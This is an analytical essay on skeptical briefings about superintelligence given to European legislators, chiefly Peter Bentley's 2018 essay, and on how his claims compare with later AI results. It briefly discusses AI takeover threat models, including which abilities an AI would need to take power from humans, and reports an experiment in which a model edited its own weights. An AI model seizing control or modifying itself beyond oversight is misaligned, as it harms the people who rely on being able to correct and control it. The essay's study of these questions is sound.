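# Skeptical briefings on superintelligence for legislators, 2016–2020, and how their claims fared

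## What legislators were told about superintelligence, and by whom

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that clearly surpasses humans across the whole range of intellectual abilities. Between 2016 and 2020, several parliaments in Europe published reports, briefings and essays on AI for their members, and some of the writers advised legislators to give superintelligence little or no attention. They called it science fiction or thought it too distant and speculative to matter for law. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, made the fullest case for this view in a March 2018 essay, the first of four in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018). The Parliament also issued the collection in Spanish as *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?*, by Bentley, Brundage and colleagues (2018).

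A few terms are central to the dispute. Narrow AI, or weak AI, is a system built for one task or a few related tasks, such as the software police use to read number plates. General AI, or AGI, is a hypothetical system with the range and flexibility of human intelligence. Olle Häggström, a statistician at Chalmers University in Sweden who wrote another of the four essays, had in mind a machine that could cope with chess, basketball, cooking, nursing and dinner conversation. German political texts call this "strong AI", which can be confusing because philosophers use the same term for a machine that has a mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", the wording that MIT Technology Review (2016) used in a survey of AI researchers.

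An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical loop in which AI improves AI, with each step making the next one faster. It is the usual explanation of how general AI might quickly become superintelligence. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. These ideas often appear together, but one can accept some and reject others. For example, general AI could arrive without an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence could turn out to be harmless.

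### How the subject reached parliaments

Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a wide public. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks recalled in a Gresham College lecture that Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had applauded the book. Wilks (2019) was unpersuaded and thought science fiction had helped to revive the idea. Musk called AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", and Hawking said in November 2017 that he feared it "may replace humans altogether". *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017), a Quillette article intended to calm such fears, quotes both remarks.

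The European Parliament took up superintelligence through its work on robotics. On 16 February 2017, members adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution with recommendations to the European Commission. It grew out of *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017), which the member Mady Delvaux had prepared for the Legal Affairs Committee. An earlier draft had a recital (one of the "whereas" clauses that precede the operative text) on the possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". The drafters feared that, if nobody prepared for it, this might threaten humanity's control over its own creation and even the survival of the species.

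Members disputed the wording of that sentence. Parltrack (2016), a website that records parliamentary amendments, lists one from October 2016 that would have replaced the call for preparation with a call for close monitoring, and moved the danger to "some future point". A committee on legal affairs was already amending a claim about superintelligence a year before the workshop that produced Bentley's essay. Greens/EFA's *The future of artificial intelligence*, a hearing invitation from one of the Parliament's political groups, cited the robotics report as an example of how AI had entered politics.

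### The workshop of 19 October 2017

María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish member of the liberal ALDE group, wanted legislators to hear from experts before they wrote more laws on AI. She later recalled that many of her colleagues had encountered phrases like "electronic personality" for perhaps the first time in the robotics debate. She asked STOA, the Parliament's body for assessing science and technology, to hold an event on whether one could be optimistic about AI. STOA titled it "Should we fear the future? Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?", and she chaired it.

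The invitation came from Philip Boucher of STOA's Scientific Foresight Unit, in *Will artificial intelligence really improve our lives?* (Boucher, 2017). He presented the topic as a disagreement between two famous men, with Musk warning of an existential threat and Gates promising that the technology would make people more productive and creative. Contrasting them this way was a little arbitrary, since Wilks counts Gates among the admirers of Bostrom's book, and Bentley's essay cites an article whose headline describes Gates as "terrified" of AI. Boucher added that both men saw opportunities as well as challenges.

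Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, gave the opening lecture. He went through long-run measures of human wellbeing and concluded that people have good reason for optimism about the future in general. Four panellists then applied the question to AI. Boucher and Lawrie (2017), in *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?*, the research service's own report of the day, summed up their positions:

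- Bentley granted that AI does well at particular tasks, but held that it "does not, and will never, have the general intelligence" to threaten humanity seriously.
- Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at Oxford, expected large and varied effects and wanted people to think about how to shape them.
- Häggström held that the chance of very bad outcomes might be small and was poorly understood, but that their gravity demanded attention all the same.
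- Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz, wanted to drop optimism and pessimism for rational risk management, with international cooperation and a global code of ethics.

Häggström also disliked the framing. In *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI* (2024), he explained that the event's marketing had provoked him into treating "both optimism and pessimism as biased distortions of the evidence at hand". His point has some force, because a legislator deciding whether to prepare for something needs an estimate of how likely it is and how bad it would be, rather than encouragement to be optimistic.

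A month later, in November, Carlos Moedas, the EU's research commissioner, also told STOA that attempts to build thinking machines did not threaten human existence, and he complained of "hysterical" coverage. According to Science|Business' *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he thought there would be time later to act against abuses.

### From the panel to the printed collection

The four panellists turned their contributions into essays; Pinker did not write one. In *Three papers on AI futurology*, Häggström (2017) described his essay as a mixture of his preparations for the day and reflections on what the others had said. The research service dated the collection 26 March 2018 and described its contents as "four opinion pieces". Boucher (2018) stressed in the announcement, *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence*, that the authors were free to argue on their own terms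 and in their own style. An endorsement from Pinker appeared above Boucher's text. Pinker praised the work of "real experts" and thought many of the hopes and fears about AI "barely grounded in reality".

According to a disclaimer in the volume, the authors alone are responsible for its content, and their opinions need not be the Parliament's. It describes the volume as background material for members and staff to use in their parliamentary work. The Parliament never adopted Bentley's view, but it did publish his essay under its own name.

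Bentley begins with a complaint that the public debate on AI rarely includes those who understand it best, the computer scientists and engineers who build it. He then divides AI into the real kind, which is hundreds of specialised programs inside ordinary products, and the fictional kind, which is the superintelligent general AI that kills everyone. Against the second he sets three "laws", which he presents as a simplified summary of decades of research:

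1. Intelligence grows only under challenge, when success at new and varied problems is rewarded.
2. Intelligence needs the right structure for each kind of problem, so more computing power is not enough.
3. Intelligence needs exhaustive testing, and the time this takes may grow exponentially as the intelligence increases.

On some points the essay is as categorical as the "will never" of the workshop report. Bentley writes that there will be no runaway AI and no singularities, or intelligence explosions. On general intelligence he is more careful than the summary of his talk suggests. He calls all AI extremely limited *at present*. In a footnote he judges humans not clever enough to create intelligence now or in the foreseeable future, and he expects that testing *may* set practical limits. Under the first law he sketches how one could grow a simple AI into a general one by giving it ever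 more complex and varied challenges, developing new algorithms to meet them, and keeping those that succeed. This suggests that he did not think general AI impossible in principle.

Bentley was blunter when he spoke. According to Häggström's essay in the volume by Bentley and colleagues, Bentley told the Brussels meeting that superintelligence is not going to emerge and that it is wholly irrational even to conceive that it will. Häggström was not a neutral witness. He accused Bentley of interrupting and pulling faces while others spoke, on a page of his blog that also gives his account of the meeting (*On Tegmark's Life 3.0*, Häggström 2017). But he gives the time of the remark on the Parliament's recording, and the remark fits what Boucher and Lawrie had reported independently.

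The difference affects how one can check Bentley's claims against later events. The passage of time cannot confirm "never", and only the arrival of a dangerous general AI could refute it. The essay's narrower claims can be tested much sooner. If a single system came to handle many unrelated tasks, that would count against the conclusions he drew from the second law, even if the system were far below human level.

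### What the foreword and the introduction made of it

In her foreword, Giménez Barbat took from Bentley the lesson that lawmakers must resist the temptation to legislate on problems that do not exist. She attributed the fear that a superintelligence will inevitably turn on humanity to an ancestral human tendency towards pessimism. Following Bentley, she described AI as mathematical algorithms limited to finding patterns, and dismissed as pure science fiction the belief that it could lead robots to want to dominate the world.

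More oddly, she cites Häggström only for a consultancy's estimate of the economic value that AI would add, and leaves out the danger that takes up most of his essay. (In the Spanish edition, the estimate is 30 billion dollars in her foreword and 50 trillion in his text.) Brundage and Metzinger also took advanced AI seriously. Brundage, whose essay defends a conditional optimism, thought it likely that people would in the long run invent systems able to do any task a human can, and did not promise that humanity would survive to benefit from them. Metzinger asked the EU to draw up a European charter on AI at once and to start work towards a global one. Bentley was the outlier among the four, but a member who read only the foreword would have taken his view for the expert view.

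Boucher's introduction is much more even-handed. If there were a single rational position on the future of AI, he wrote, it would be "more nuanced than unbridled optimism or crippling fear". He gave engineers an important role in judging what is technically possible, but held that "no discipline has a monopoly on wisdom", which is in tension with Bentley's claim that the builders of AI understand it best. In the English text, which PubAffairs Bruxelles reposted, he also said that the authors had "carte blanche". A year later, in the STOA briefing *Why artificial intelligence matters* (Boucher, 2019), he moved slightly closer to the sceptics. He contrasted tools for cancer diagnosis with self-replicating robots that might have extreme implications centuries from now, and called the robots "a speculated and unlikely future", though he still thought all kinds of AI worthy of discussion.

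### Two questions in place of one

Häggström's most useful contribution was to take the dispute apart. Whether superintelligence poses a real risk of catastrophe depends, he argued, on two separate questions:

1. Will AI development eventually produce superintelligence and, if so, when and how quickly?
2. What would a superintelligent AI be inclined to do once it existed, and could that be dangerous?

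The risk is real only if the answer to both questions is yes. At the meeting, Bentley answered no to the first. Pinker answered no to the second, arguing that nobody has to build a machine with dangerous goals. Häggström noticed that the two men seemed delighted to be on the same side, although their reasons were quite different. In print, Bentley also touched on the second question, writing that there was no evidence that a superintelligence would want to harm people, but his three laws all concern the first.

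The probability of catastrophe is the probability that superintelligence arrives, multiplied by the probability that it does catastrophic harm if it arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that a sceptic puts each at one in ten. The product is one in a hundred, and few governments would ignore a one per cent chance of everyone dying. A sceptic who tells legislators that they can safely ignore superintelligence therefore needs to be nearly certain either that it will not arrive or that it would not do catastrophic harm. Bentley openly claimed such certainty, and Häggström attacked him for it. Häggström thought superintelligence might arrive within decades, within centuries or never, and that nobody could rule out the early dates.

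### Other parliaments

Sceptical advice of this kind also appeared outside Brussels. In the United Kingdom, a House of Commons committee in 2016 and a House of Lords committee in 2018 discussed general AI briefly before turning to nearer-term concerns. In Germany, the Bundestag's study commission on AI, which reported in 2020, also set "strong AI" aside. British members could hear the argument in less formal settings too. *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*, from the cross-party APPG for Future Generations, includes a speaker who expected AI to spread from one separate domain to the next without an intelligence explosion, and who advised policymakers not to fear that machines would seize control.

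The French parliament had a similar report a year before Bentley's essay appeared. Its office for scientific and technological assessment, OPECST, serves both chambers roughly as STOA serves the European Parliament. On 14 March 2017, OPECST's members unanimously adopted *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (de Ganay and Gillot, 2017), whose title translates as "For a controlled, useful and demystified artificial intelligence". The deputy Claude de Ganay and the senator Dominique Gillot wrote it after a request from the Senate's economic affairs committee.

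*Toward a Controlled, Useful and Demystified Artificial Intelligence*, the English summary by de Ganay and Gillot, begins with an open letter of January 2015 in which, according to the rapporteurs, 700 researchers and entrepreneurs warned of AI's dangers. They found "no scientific basis or serious argument" behind the letter and blamed it for feeding irrational anxieties. Their fifteen proposals include public awareness campaigns and vigilance about "extravagant and alarmist uses" of the concept of AI. They were more careful than Bentley about superintelligence. They excluded it from the short- to medium-term risks and called its imminence "just a fantasy", but treated the long-term threat as uncertain. They did not define these periods in years, so it is hard to say when their forecast could be judged.

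OPECST returned to the subject after the release of ChatGPT. On 28 November 2024 it examined a follow-up report, and its vice-president, Pierre Henriet, remarked that a new technological revolution had taken place in the six years since a government-commissioned study of 2018. Its judgment on general AI had barely changed. According to the minutes in OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 198* (2024), the senator Corinne Narassiguin, one of the new rapporteurs, told the meeting that an AI beyond human abilities remained an uncertain and distant hypothesis. Her reasons were new, however, because she now had to address the scaling laws, the observed regularities by which models improve with more data and computing power. She judged them too fragile a basis for predicting such an AI.

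## The claim that no single system can be generally intelligent

The scaling laws that Narassiguin had to answer in 2024 bear directly on the second of Bentley's three laws, that intelligence needs the right structure. He aimed it at people who think that more is always better. As he describes their reasoning, a human brain has a hundred billion neurons, so an AI with a trillion simulated neurons will be cleverer than a human. His reply, in the volume by Bentley and colleagues, goes roughly like this:

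1. The organisation of the neurons matters, and their number does not. Animals do remarkably clever things with few of them.
2. Each type of problem needs its own structure. A brain uses one type of neural structure to see, another to move muscles and another to store memories.
3. No universal structure suits every problem. Bentley takes this from a mathematical result, the No Free Lunch theorem.
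4. A more general AI therefore needs a new structure for each new type of problem, and somebody has to invent it and fit it in without upsetting the structures that already work.
5. Nobody has the mathematics to predict what a new structure will be able to do, so the inventors have to proceed by trial and error.

He concluded that nobody can create general-purpose intelligence with a single approach. Engineers instead build a specialised solution for each problem and use each one separately.

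Bentley's starting point, that processors do nothing without a program, is hard to dispute, and probably no one who worried about superintelligence thought otherwise. The biological evidence supports him less well. He notes himself that after an injury, some parts of a brain can change their structure and take over part of the lost functions, which suggests that this tissue is at least partly general-purpose. His argument therefore depends mostly on the theorem. Without it, he has shown that specialised structures are common, which falls far short of showing that a general one is impossible.

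### No Free Lunch with three inputs

David Wolpert published the theorem for machine learning in 1996. A year later, he and William Macready published a companion theorem for optimisation, the search for the best solution among many. Bentley cites both. In the learning version, a "learner" is any procedure that takes labelled examples and predicts the labels of cases it has not seen.

Suppose there are only three possible inputs, A, B and C, and the right label for each is either yes or no, which makes eight possible labellings. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C. A learner called "Repeat" predicts that C has the same label as B, and one called "Reverse" predicts the opposite label.

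| A (seen) | B (seen) | C (unseen) | Repeat | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

If a learner sees yes/no labels for A and B and must predict the label for C, exactly two labellings of all three fit what it has seen, one with C as yes and one with C as no. Its prediction is right for one and wrong for the other, so every learner, however clever, is right for four of the eight possible labellings. The full no-free-lunch theorem extends this result to any number of inputs. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states that every learner has an average accuracy of 50 per cent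 on unseen examples across all yes/no problems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives a version that counts errors, in which any given level of error occurs in the same number of possible situations for every learner.

This depends on counting the eight labellings equally. Suppose instead that C has the same label as B in nine problems out of ten, as might happen if the inputs were three consecutive minutes and the question was whether it is raining. Repeat is then right 90 per cent of the time and Reverse 10 per cent. The theorem is still true, but its equal weighting assumes that rain at noon does not help predict rain a minute later.

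Häggström had written about this assumption in *Uniform distribution is a model assumption* (2007), a decade before he met Bentley. The paper's title summarizes the objection that treating every possible problem as equally likely is a claim about the world. That claim is false of the world people and machines learn from. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) lists Häggström's paper among its references.

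Under another version of the theorem, which makes no assumption about averages, every learner does badly on some task that another learner would perform perfectly. Bentley could have relied on this version, and it is probably closer to what he had in mind when he wrote that no structure suits all problems. But a general AI only has to cope with the tasks that people care about, which are a tiny and unusual selection of those a mathematician can define.

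Bentley also drops a qualification. He first writes that each new problem needs a tailored algorithm *if we want the most effective intelligence*, but a few lines later he treats the tailored algorithm as necessary. The difference is large, because a system could come second to some specialist at every task and still be general. Calculators are better than humans at arithmetic and dogs are better at smelling, but nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence.

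The No Free Lunch theorem also applies to humans, since a brain is a learner that predicts unseen cases from seen ones. Wolpert accepted this in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), where he treats human scientists as learning algorithms subject to his results. If the theorem ruled out general intelligence in software, it would rule it out in humans too.

### Why one learner can handle many problems

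Goldblum and colleagues use Kolmogorov complexity to describe what real problems have in common. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A one-line program can print a million zeros, so they have low complexity. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list of results will reproduce it.

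Nearly all possible data resemble the coin tosses. A bound given by Goldblum and colleagues implies that at most about one in a thousand strings of zeros and ones, whatever their length, has a description at least 11 digits shorter. Averaging over all possible datasets therefore amounts to averaging over noise, from which nobody could learn anything. Along these lines, they proved their own No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that if the labels are random and there are enough of them, no model of limited size will do noticeably better than chance. Real datasets, by contrast, compress well. A network that predicts labels better than chance can be part of a shorter description of them, and the researchers used trained networks to compress many real datasets this way.

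In their most telling experiment, the researchers took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web links, and turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column. They then trained a convolutional network, a design meant for photographs, to predict the labels. Neighbouring pixels in these images were not related as they usually are in photographs, so the assumptions built into the network were of no use, but it still predicted well. The researchers attributed this almost entirely to the fact that the network tends towards simple solutions and most real data has simple patterns.

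Language models also favour simplicity. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences as the formulas behind them became more complex. Even untrained copies of its predecessor GPT-2 with random parameters favoured simple repeating sequences.

Some problems do suit one design better than another, but a program can make that choice. Goldblum and colleagues imagine a developer who tries out 100 million models and keeps the one with the best score on 20,000 test examples. One might expect the winner to be a fluke. They calculate that, with a probability above 99 per cent, its error on new examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the test. The selection program and its stock of models together make up one learner, so even a world in which every problem needed its own model would leave room for a general system. (The calculation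 covers choosing among models that someone can already write down. Inventing a new one is harder, although they point out that a few lines of code are enough to describe a good design.)

They write that "the no free lunch theorems should play no part" in discussions of what assumptions to build into models.

This is a position paper, and its experiments concern fairly modest prediction problems. A shared preference for simplicity helps to explain why a network designed for photographs also works on airline-delay data, but it does not show that any network could run a household. Goldblum and colleagues also list weaknesses of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. It uses a limited amount of computation on each input, and it fails at some simple problems with a recursive structure, in which one step contains a smaller copy of the whole. Bentley would have had a better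 case with weaknesses like these, since they concern actual machines. But the remedies researchers are exploring, such as letting a model compute for longer or giving it an external memory, change a general design rather than add separate inventions for speech, driving and washing dishes.

### Halting and Rice's theorem

Bentley also draws on two theorems about computation. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to almost any question about what a program computes. Bentley infers from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can debug another perfectly, and therefore that an AI that modifies itself could never verify without experiments that a change works in all cases.

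Here too, the theorems rule out only a method that works on every program. A program that just adds two numbers clearly halts, and computer scientists have proved far more complicated programs correct, including a compiler for the C language. Human programmers have no such universal method either, yet they improve AI systems. Experiments would not give Bentley the certainty he finds missing, because no finite number of tests can cover infinitely many cases.

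### The brain as a counterexample

Häggström recalled hearing basically one argument from Bentley in Brussels, which was that, in developers' experience, each new algorithm solves one problem, improving quickly at first and then with diminishing returns. The next problem requires another algorithm and more hard work. Häggström replied that algorithms "with a more open-ended problem-solving capacity" are known to exist, because the human brain runs one.

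One possible answer to this, found in Bentley's essay, is that a brain solves its problems with countless structures in different combinations, so it is not an example of a single method. That is fair, but if a brain is a collection of specialised parts and is also generally intelligent, then a collection of specialised parts can be generally intelligent, and engineers can try to build one. The remaining dispute is about how hard that would be.

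In his own essay in the 2018 collection, Häggström went further and argued that superintelligence is possible in principle. He reasoned that the human mind is the work of physical matter, with no divine spark, and that evolution produced the brain without coming anywhere near the best possible arrangement of matter for intelligence, so better arrangements must exist. He used the Church–Turing thesis, roughly the idea that a computer can carry out any step-by-step calculation that anything else can, to argue that a computer can simulate such an arrangement. He concluded that some computer program would be superintelligent.

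The second step seems safe, because a brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about as much power as a dim light bulb. The third is weaker than it looks, because a simulation might be possible but far too slow to be useful. In *Superintelligence*, a blog post that shares its title with Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is confident that people can build machines smarter than themselves. He is far from certain that they can build vastly smarter ones, since many computing problems become exponentially harder as they grow.

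So the argument works against the "will never" that Boucher and Lawrie reported from the workshop, if Bentley meant that general AI is impossible. It does not show how long the search for the program would take, and Häggström wrote that nobody knows. The roboticist Rodney Brooks accepts the principle but remains a sceptic. He writes that he would never have gone into AI if he did not think general AI possible, but "perhaps we humans are just not smart enough" to work out how to make it. Bentley makes the same point in a footnote. This position is more defensible than an appeal to No Free Lunch, although it is a guess about human ability that no theorem supports.

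### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

Two years after Bentley's essay, OpenAI's GPT-3 provided a fairly direct test of whether more resources make a system more capable. It had nearly the same design as GPT-2, from 2019, but 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reported that when users included a few examples of a task in their input, GPT-3 would attempt the task without further training. The tasks included translation, simple arithmetic and unscrambling words. Häggström (2021), in *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument*, emphasised that the improvement had come from "brute-force upscaling" and no new methods, and added that nobody knew where the limit was.

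The second law was partly right, because structure did matter. GPT-3 was a transformer, a design that researchers at Google had published in 2017, and older designs made poorer use of extra data and computing power. Later developers also added new stages of training, so progress didn't come from size alone. But Bentley had predicted that each new type of problem would need its own structure, and GPT-3 learned some translation and some arithmetic, two very different tasks, from the same training with the same structure.

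### The six tasks

The most checkable sentence in Bentley's essay is a list. No AI on the planet, he wrote, not even one based on deep learning, could use the same method to process speech, drive a car, learn to play a complex video game, control a robot running along a busy city street, wash dishes in a sink and plan an investment strategy for a company. As a description of March 2018 this was true. He also meant it as evidence for his general conclusion, and there the verdict depends on what "the same method" is. It could be any of these:

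- **One trained model:** a single network, with one set of learned parameters, does all the tasks.
- **A shared architecture:** the tasks use the same network design, but developers train a separate copy for each.
- **A system of several parts:** separately built components work together.

Häggström's example in the 2018 collection was an AI that had learned to play a range of Atari video games. Mnih and colleagues described the system in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). It used one network design with the same settings for 49 games, but was trained afresh on each. This shared architecture already removed the need for a separate invention for every game. Reed and colleagues at DeepMind went further in *A Generalist Agent* (2022). Their network, Gato, was one trained model that used the same parameters for 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, describing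 images, chatting and stacking blocks with a real robot arm, though its performance was often mediocre.

Speech is the easiest of Bentley's six tasks. ChatGPT's voice feature originally used three models in sequence, one to turn speech into text, one to write a reply and one to read it aloud. OpenAI replaced them with GPT-4o, a single network trained on text, images and sound together, as it explained in *Hello GPT-4o* (2024). The same model can also write an investment strategy for a company. Bentley did not specify how good the strategy had to be, and there are reasons to be careful with one written by a model. In autumn 2025 Nof1 gave six language models 10,000 dollars each to trade cryptocurrencies, and four lost money.

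*EMMA* (Hwang and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo further trained Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to turn camera images into a planned path for the car, written out as text. The result was a research model with serious limits. It could take in only a few images at a time, and it didn't use lidar or radar, which Waymo's commercial cars rely on. It counts as a shared architecture with extra training for driving.

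In May 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, a long role-playing game. An independent programmer had built the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its decisions. The harness also gave the model map details that a human player would have to read off the screen. So the player was a system of several parts, although one general-purpose model made most of the decisions.

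The last two tasks need a robot body. In *NaVILA* (2024), Cheng and colleagues combined two networks to steer legged robots by instructions in everyday language. A vision-language model turns the instructions and images of the scene into short commands such as "turn right 30 degrees", and a separate network moves the legs. The robots walked through homes and outdoor spaces, which is easier than running through a crowd. For housework, the company Physical Intelligence described a model called *π0.5* (2025) that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes where it had never trained, and put dishes into the sink. That December, the company reported that a later model had washed a greasy frying pan after engineers trained it specifically for that task.

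None of these projects covers all six tasks with one trained model, so Bentley's sentence has not clearly been shown to be false on the strictest reading. It has been shown to be false as a claim about architecture. Transformers do much of the processing in all six cases, and several of the systems for cars and robots began as general-purpose models trained on text and images. Developers mostly trained a general model further rather than designing a new architecture for each task and starting from scratch.

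### Unfamiliar games

A defender of Bentley could object that developers chose these tasks in advance and collected data for them. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation, built a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3 that comes close to testing systems on problems nobody prepared them for. It consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player must work out by trial and error what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Humans can solve all the games behind the foundation's verified scores. The foundation does not publish these games, so developers cannot easily write a separate program for each.

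The scores rose quickly in 2026. The April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best result among leading models at the March launch was 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 July the foundation reported 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5. On 3 September it published two results for OpenAI's new model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

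The two September figures come from different harnesses, so the gap between them doesn't show progress over time. The foundation's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, which makes its 62.7 per cent the figure to compare with earlier ones. The 99.9 per cent came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game. More than a third of that score depended on the software around the model. The added structure clearly helped, which might lend Bentley's view some support, but managing a model's memory is a general aid, quite unlike the new structure that he thought every new challenge would require.

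Results from games on a grid also support only limited conclusions. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks warns that people who watch an AI system do one task immediately estimate its competence at related tasks, and that their estimates are usually far too high. The foundation itself said it was not claiming that Astra was general AI.

### Household robots and common sense

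Housework is still a good place to look for failures, since a model that can explain quantum mechanics may be unable to help with the dishes. In October 2025 Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried Neo, a humanoid robot that 1X was selling for household use. It took about five minutes to put three items into a dishwasher while a human operator controlled it remotely.

Sceptics often take failures of common sense as proof that general AI must be far away. Häggström disputed this inference in his 2021 post, using the example of a camera system that was supposed to follow the ball in a football match but followed a linesman's bald head instead. He argued that "common sense" is mostly a label for whatever humans still do better than machines. General AI by definition has no such gaps, so critics will be able to point to some failure of common sense until it arrives. The existence of such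 failures therefore doesn't show how far away it is.

Häggström added that an AI could just as well point to how humans play chess and conclude that they lack common sense. He also mentioned a program that solved Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes around a maze, better than any human, apparently without ever learning what every beginner notices at once, that a box in a corner is stuck there for good. He saw no clear reason why a machine could not also be very effective at a dangerous task while missing something obvious about it. He thought the important question was which abilities an AI would need to take power from humans. Skill at board games, in his view, probably mattered little and the use of language more, since people exert much of their control over the world through language.

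The argument is sound, but it shows only that one failure is poor evidence that general AI is far off. It does not show that general AI is near, and a pattern of failures can still be informative. If robots kept struggling with the same chores for ten years while models improved quickly at everything done on a screen, that would suggest that physical skills need something the current approach lacks.

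Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks something is missing. He calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He wants machines that learn how the physical world behaves and use this to plan their actions, and he thinks text alone cannot teach them that. His view fits the trouble with household robots better than it fits the results on ARC-AGI-3. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another long-standing critic of language models, disputed in September that GPT-6 Astra was general AI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026). Marcus could be right about GPT-6 Astra and Bentley still be wrong, because a system may handle many unrelated tasks without having the full range of human abilities.

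Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, treats intelligence as a varied collection of abilities in his book *Artificial General Intelligence* (2024). He questions whether "general" intelligence is one well-defined thing that a machine either has or lacks. LeCun has said something similar about people, whom he considers highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly to LeCun in December 2025. Hassabis agreed that, because of No Free Lunch, any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that brains and the best AI models are general in another sense, since their designs could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that they disagreed largely about vocabulary. He also expects machines to surpass humans eventually, so his criticism of the word "general"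 does not support Bentley's "never".

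## The claim that AI cannot improve itself beyond control

Hassabis said his kind of generality required enough time, memory and data. Bentley's first and third laws concern how hard it is to turn such resources into intelligence, and he presented them as limits on self-improvement. Under the first law, intelligence grows only when something forces it to, and under the third, every gain needs so much testing that progress slows.

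*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to the mathematician Irving John Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed every human at such activities could therefore design a better machine, which could then design an even better one.

### A number-plate reader left to itself

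Bentley, in the volume he wrote with colleagues, gives the example of software that police use to read number plates. If a programmer let it rewrite its own code, it would still process only number plates and would gain nothing from getting better at anything else, so Bentley expects no increase in intelligence. He sees the same pattern in nature, where most organisms have no brain because their problems don't require one. He concludes that an AI will become only as intelligent as people encourage or force it to become.

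Bentley is right about the number-plate reader, but his example rules out only growth without pressure, which an intelligence explosion does not require. In Good's version, the machine has the demanding task of designing its successor. Bentley's recipe for growing a simple AI into a general one does not require a human to write each challenge or pick each winner. If software can do both, the first law describes how a runaway process would work.

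### Challenges without a human examiner

In the same week as the Brussels workshop, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It knew only the rules and began with random moves. Whenever it improved, so did its opponent, and the rules determined who had won. After three days it won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The first law would predict this, since the program had a constant challenge and a reward for success. People chose the game and wrote the training procedure, but after that they supplied no challenges.

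Go is a single kind of problem, however, and Bentley thought the challenges had to be varied. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a language model that sets itself programming puzzles of three kinds. In one, it sees a program and an input and has to predict the output. In another, it sees the program and the output and has to find a suitable input. In the last, it sees several inputs and outputs and has to write the program. The procedure repeats these steps:

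1. The model looks at some earlier puzzles and proposes new ones.
2. A computer runs the proposed programs and throws out any that crash, do something unsafe or give different results on different runs.
3. The model tries to solve the remaining puzzles, and the computer checks its answers.
4. Training rewards the model for correct answers, and also for proposing puzzles that it can solve only some of the time.

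The last step keeps the puzzles difficult as the model improves, because the proposer gets no reward for a puzzle the model always solves. Humans still contributed a great deal, since the model had learned from human text before it set its first puzzle.

AI companies now use reinforcement learning on a large scale. In this method, a system tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that earn reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an early account of this in January 2025. It rewarded a model called R1-Zero for correct answers to mathematical and programming problems, and during training the model's score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

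A recent experiment comes closer to Bentley's self-modifying number-plate reader. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes how researchers at the University of Illinois and five other American universities let a model edit its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. They gave it practice maths problems with marked answers, switched off the usual training tools, and let it test an edit on itself up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight reported sessions, and three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. Every session began from the original weights, so gains did not accumulate. Nobody appears to have replicated the work yet.

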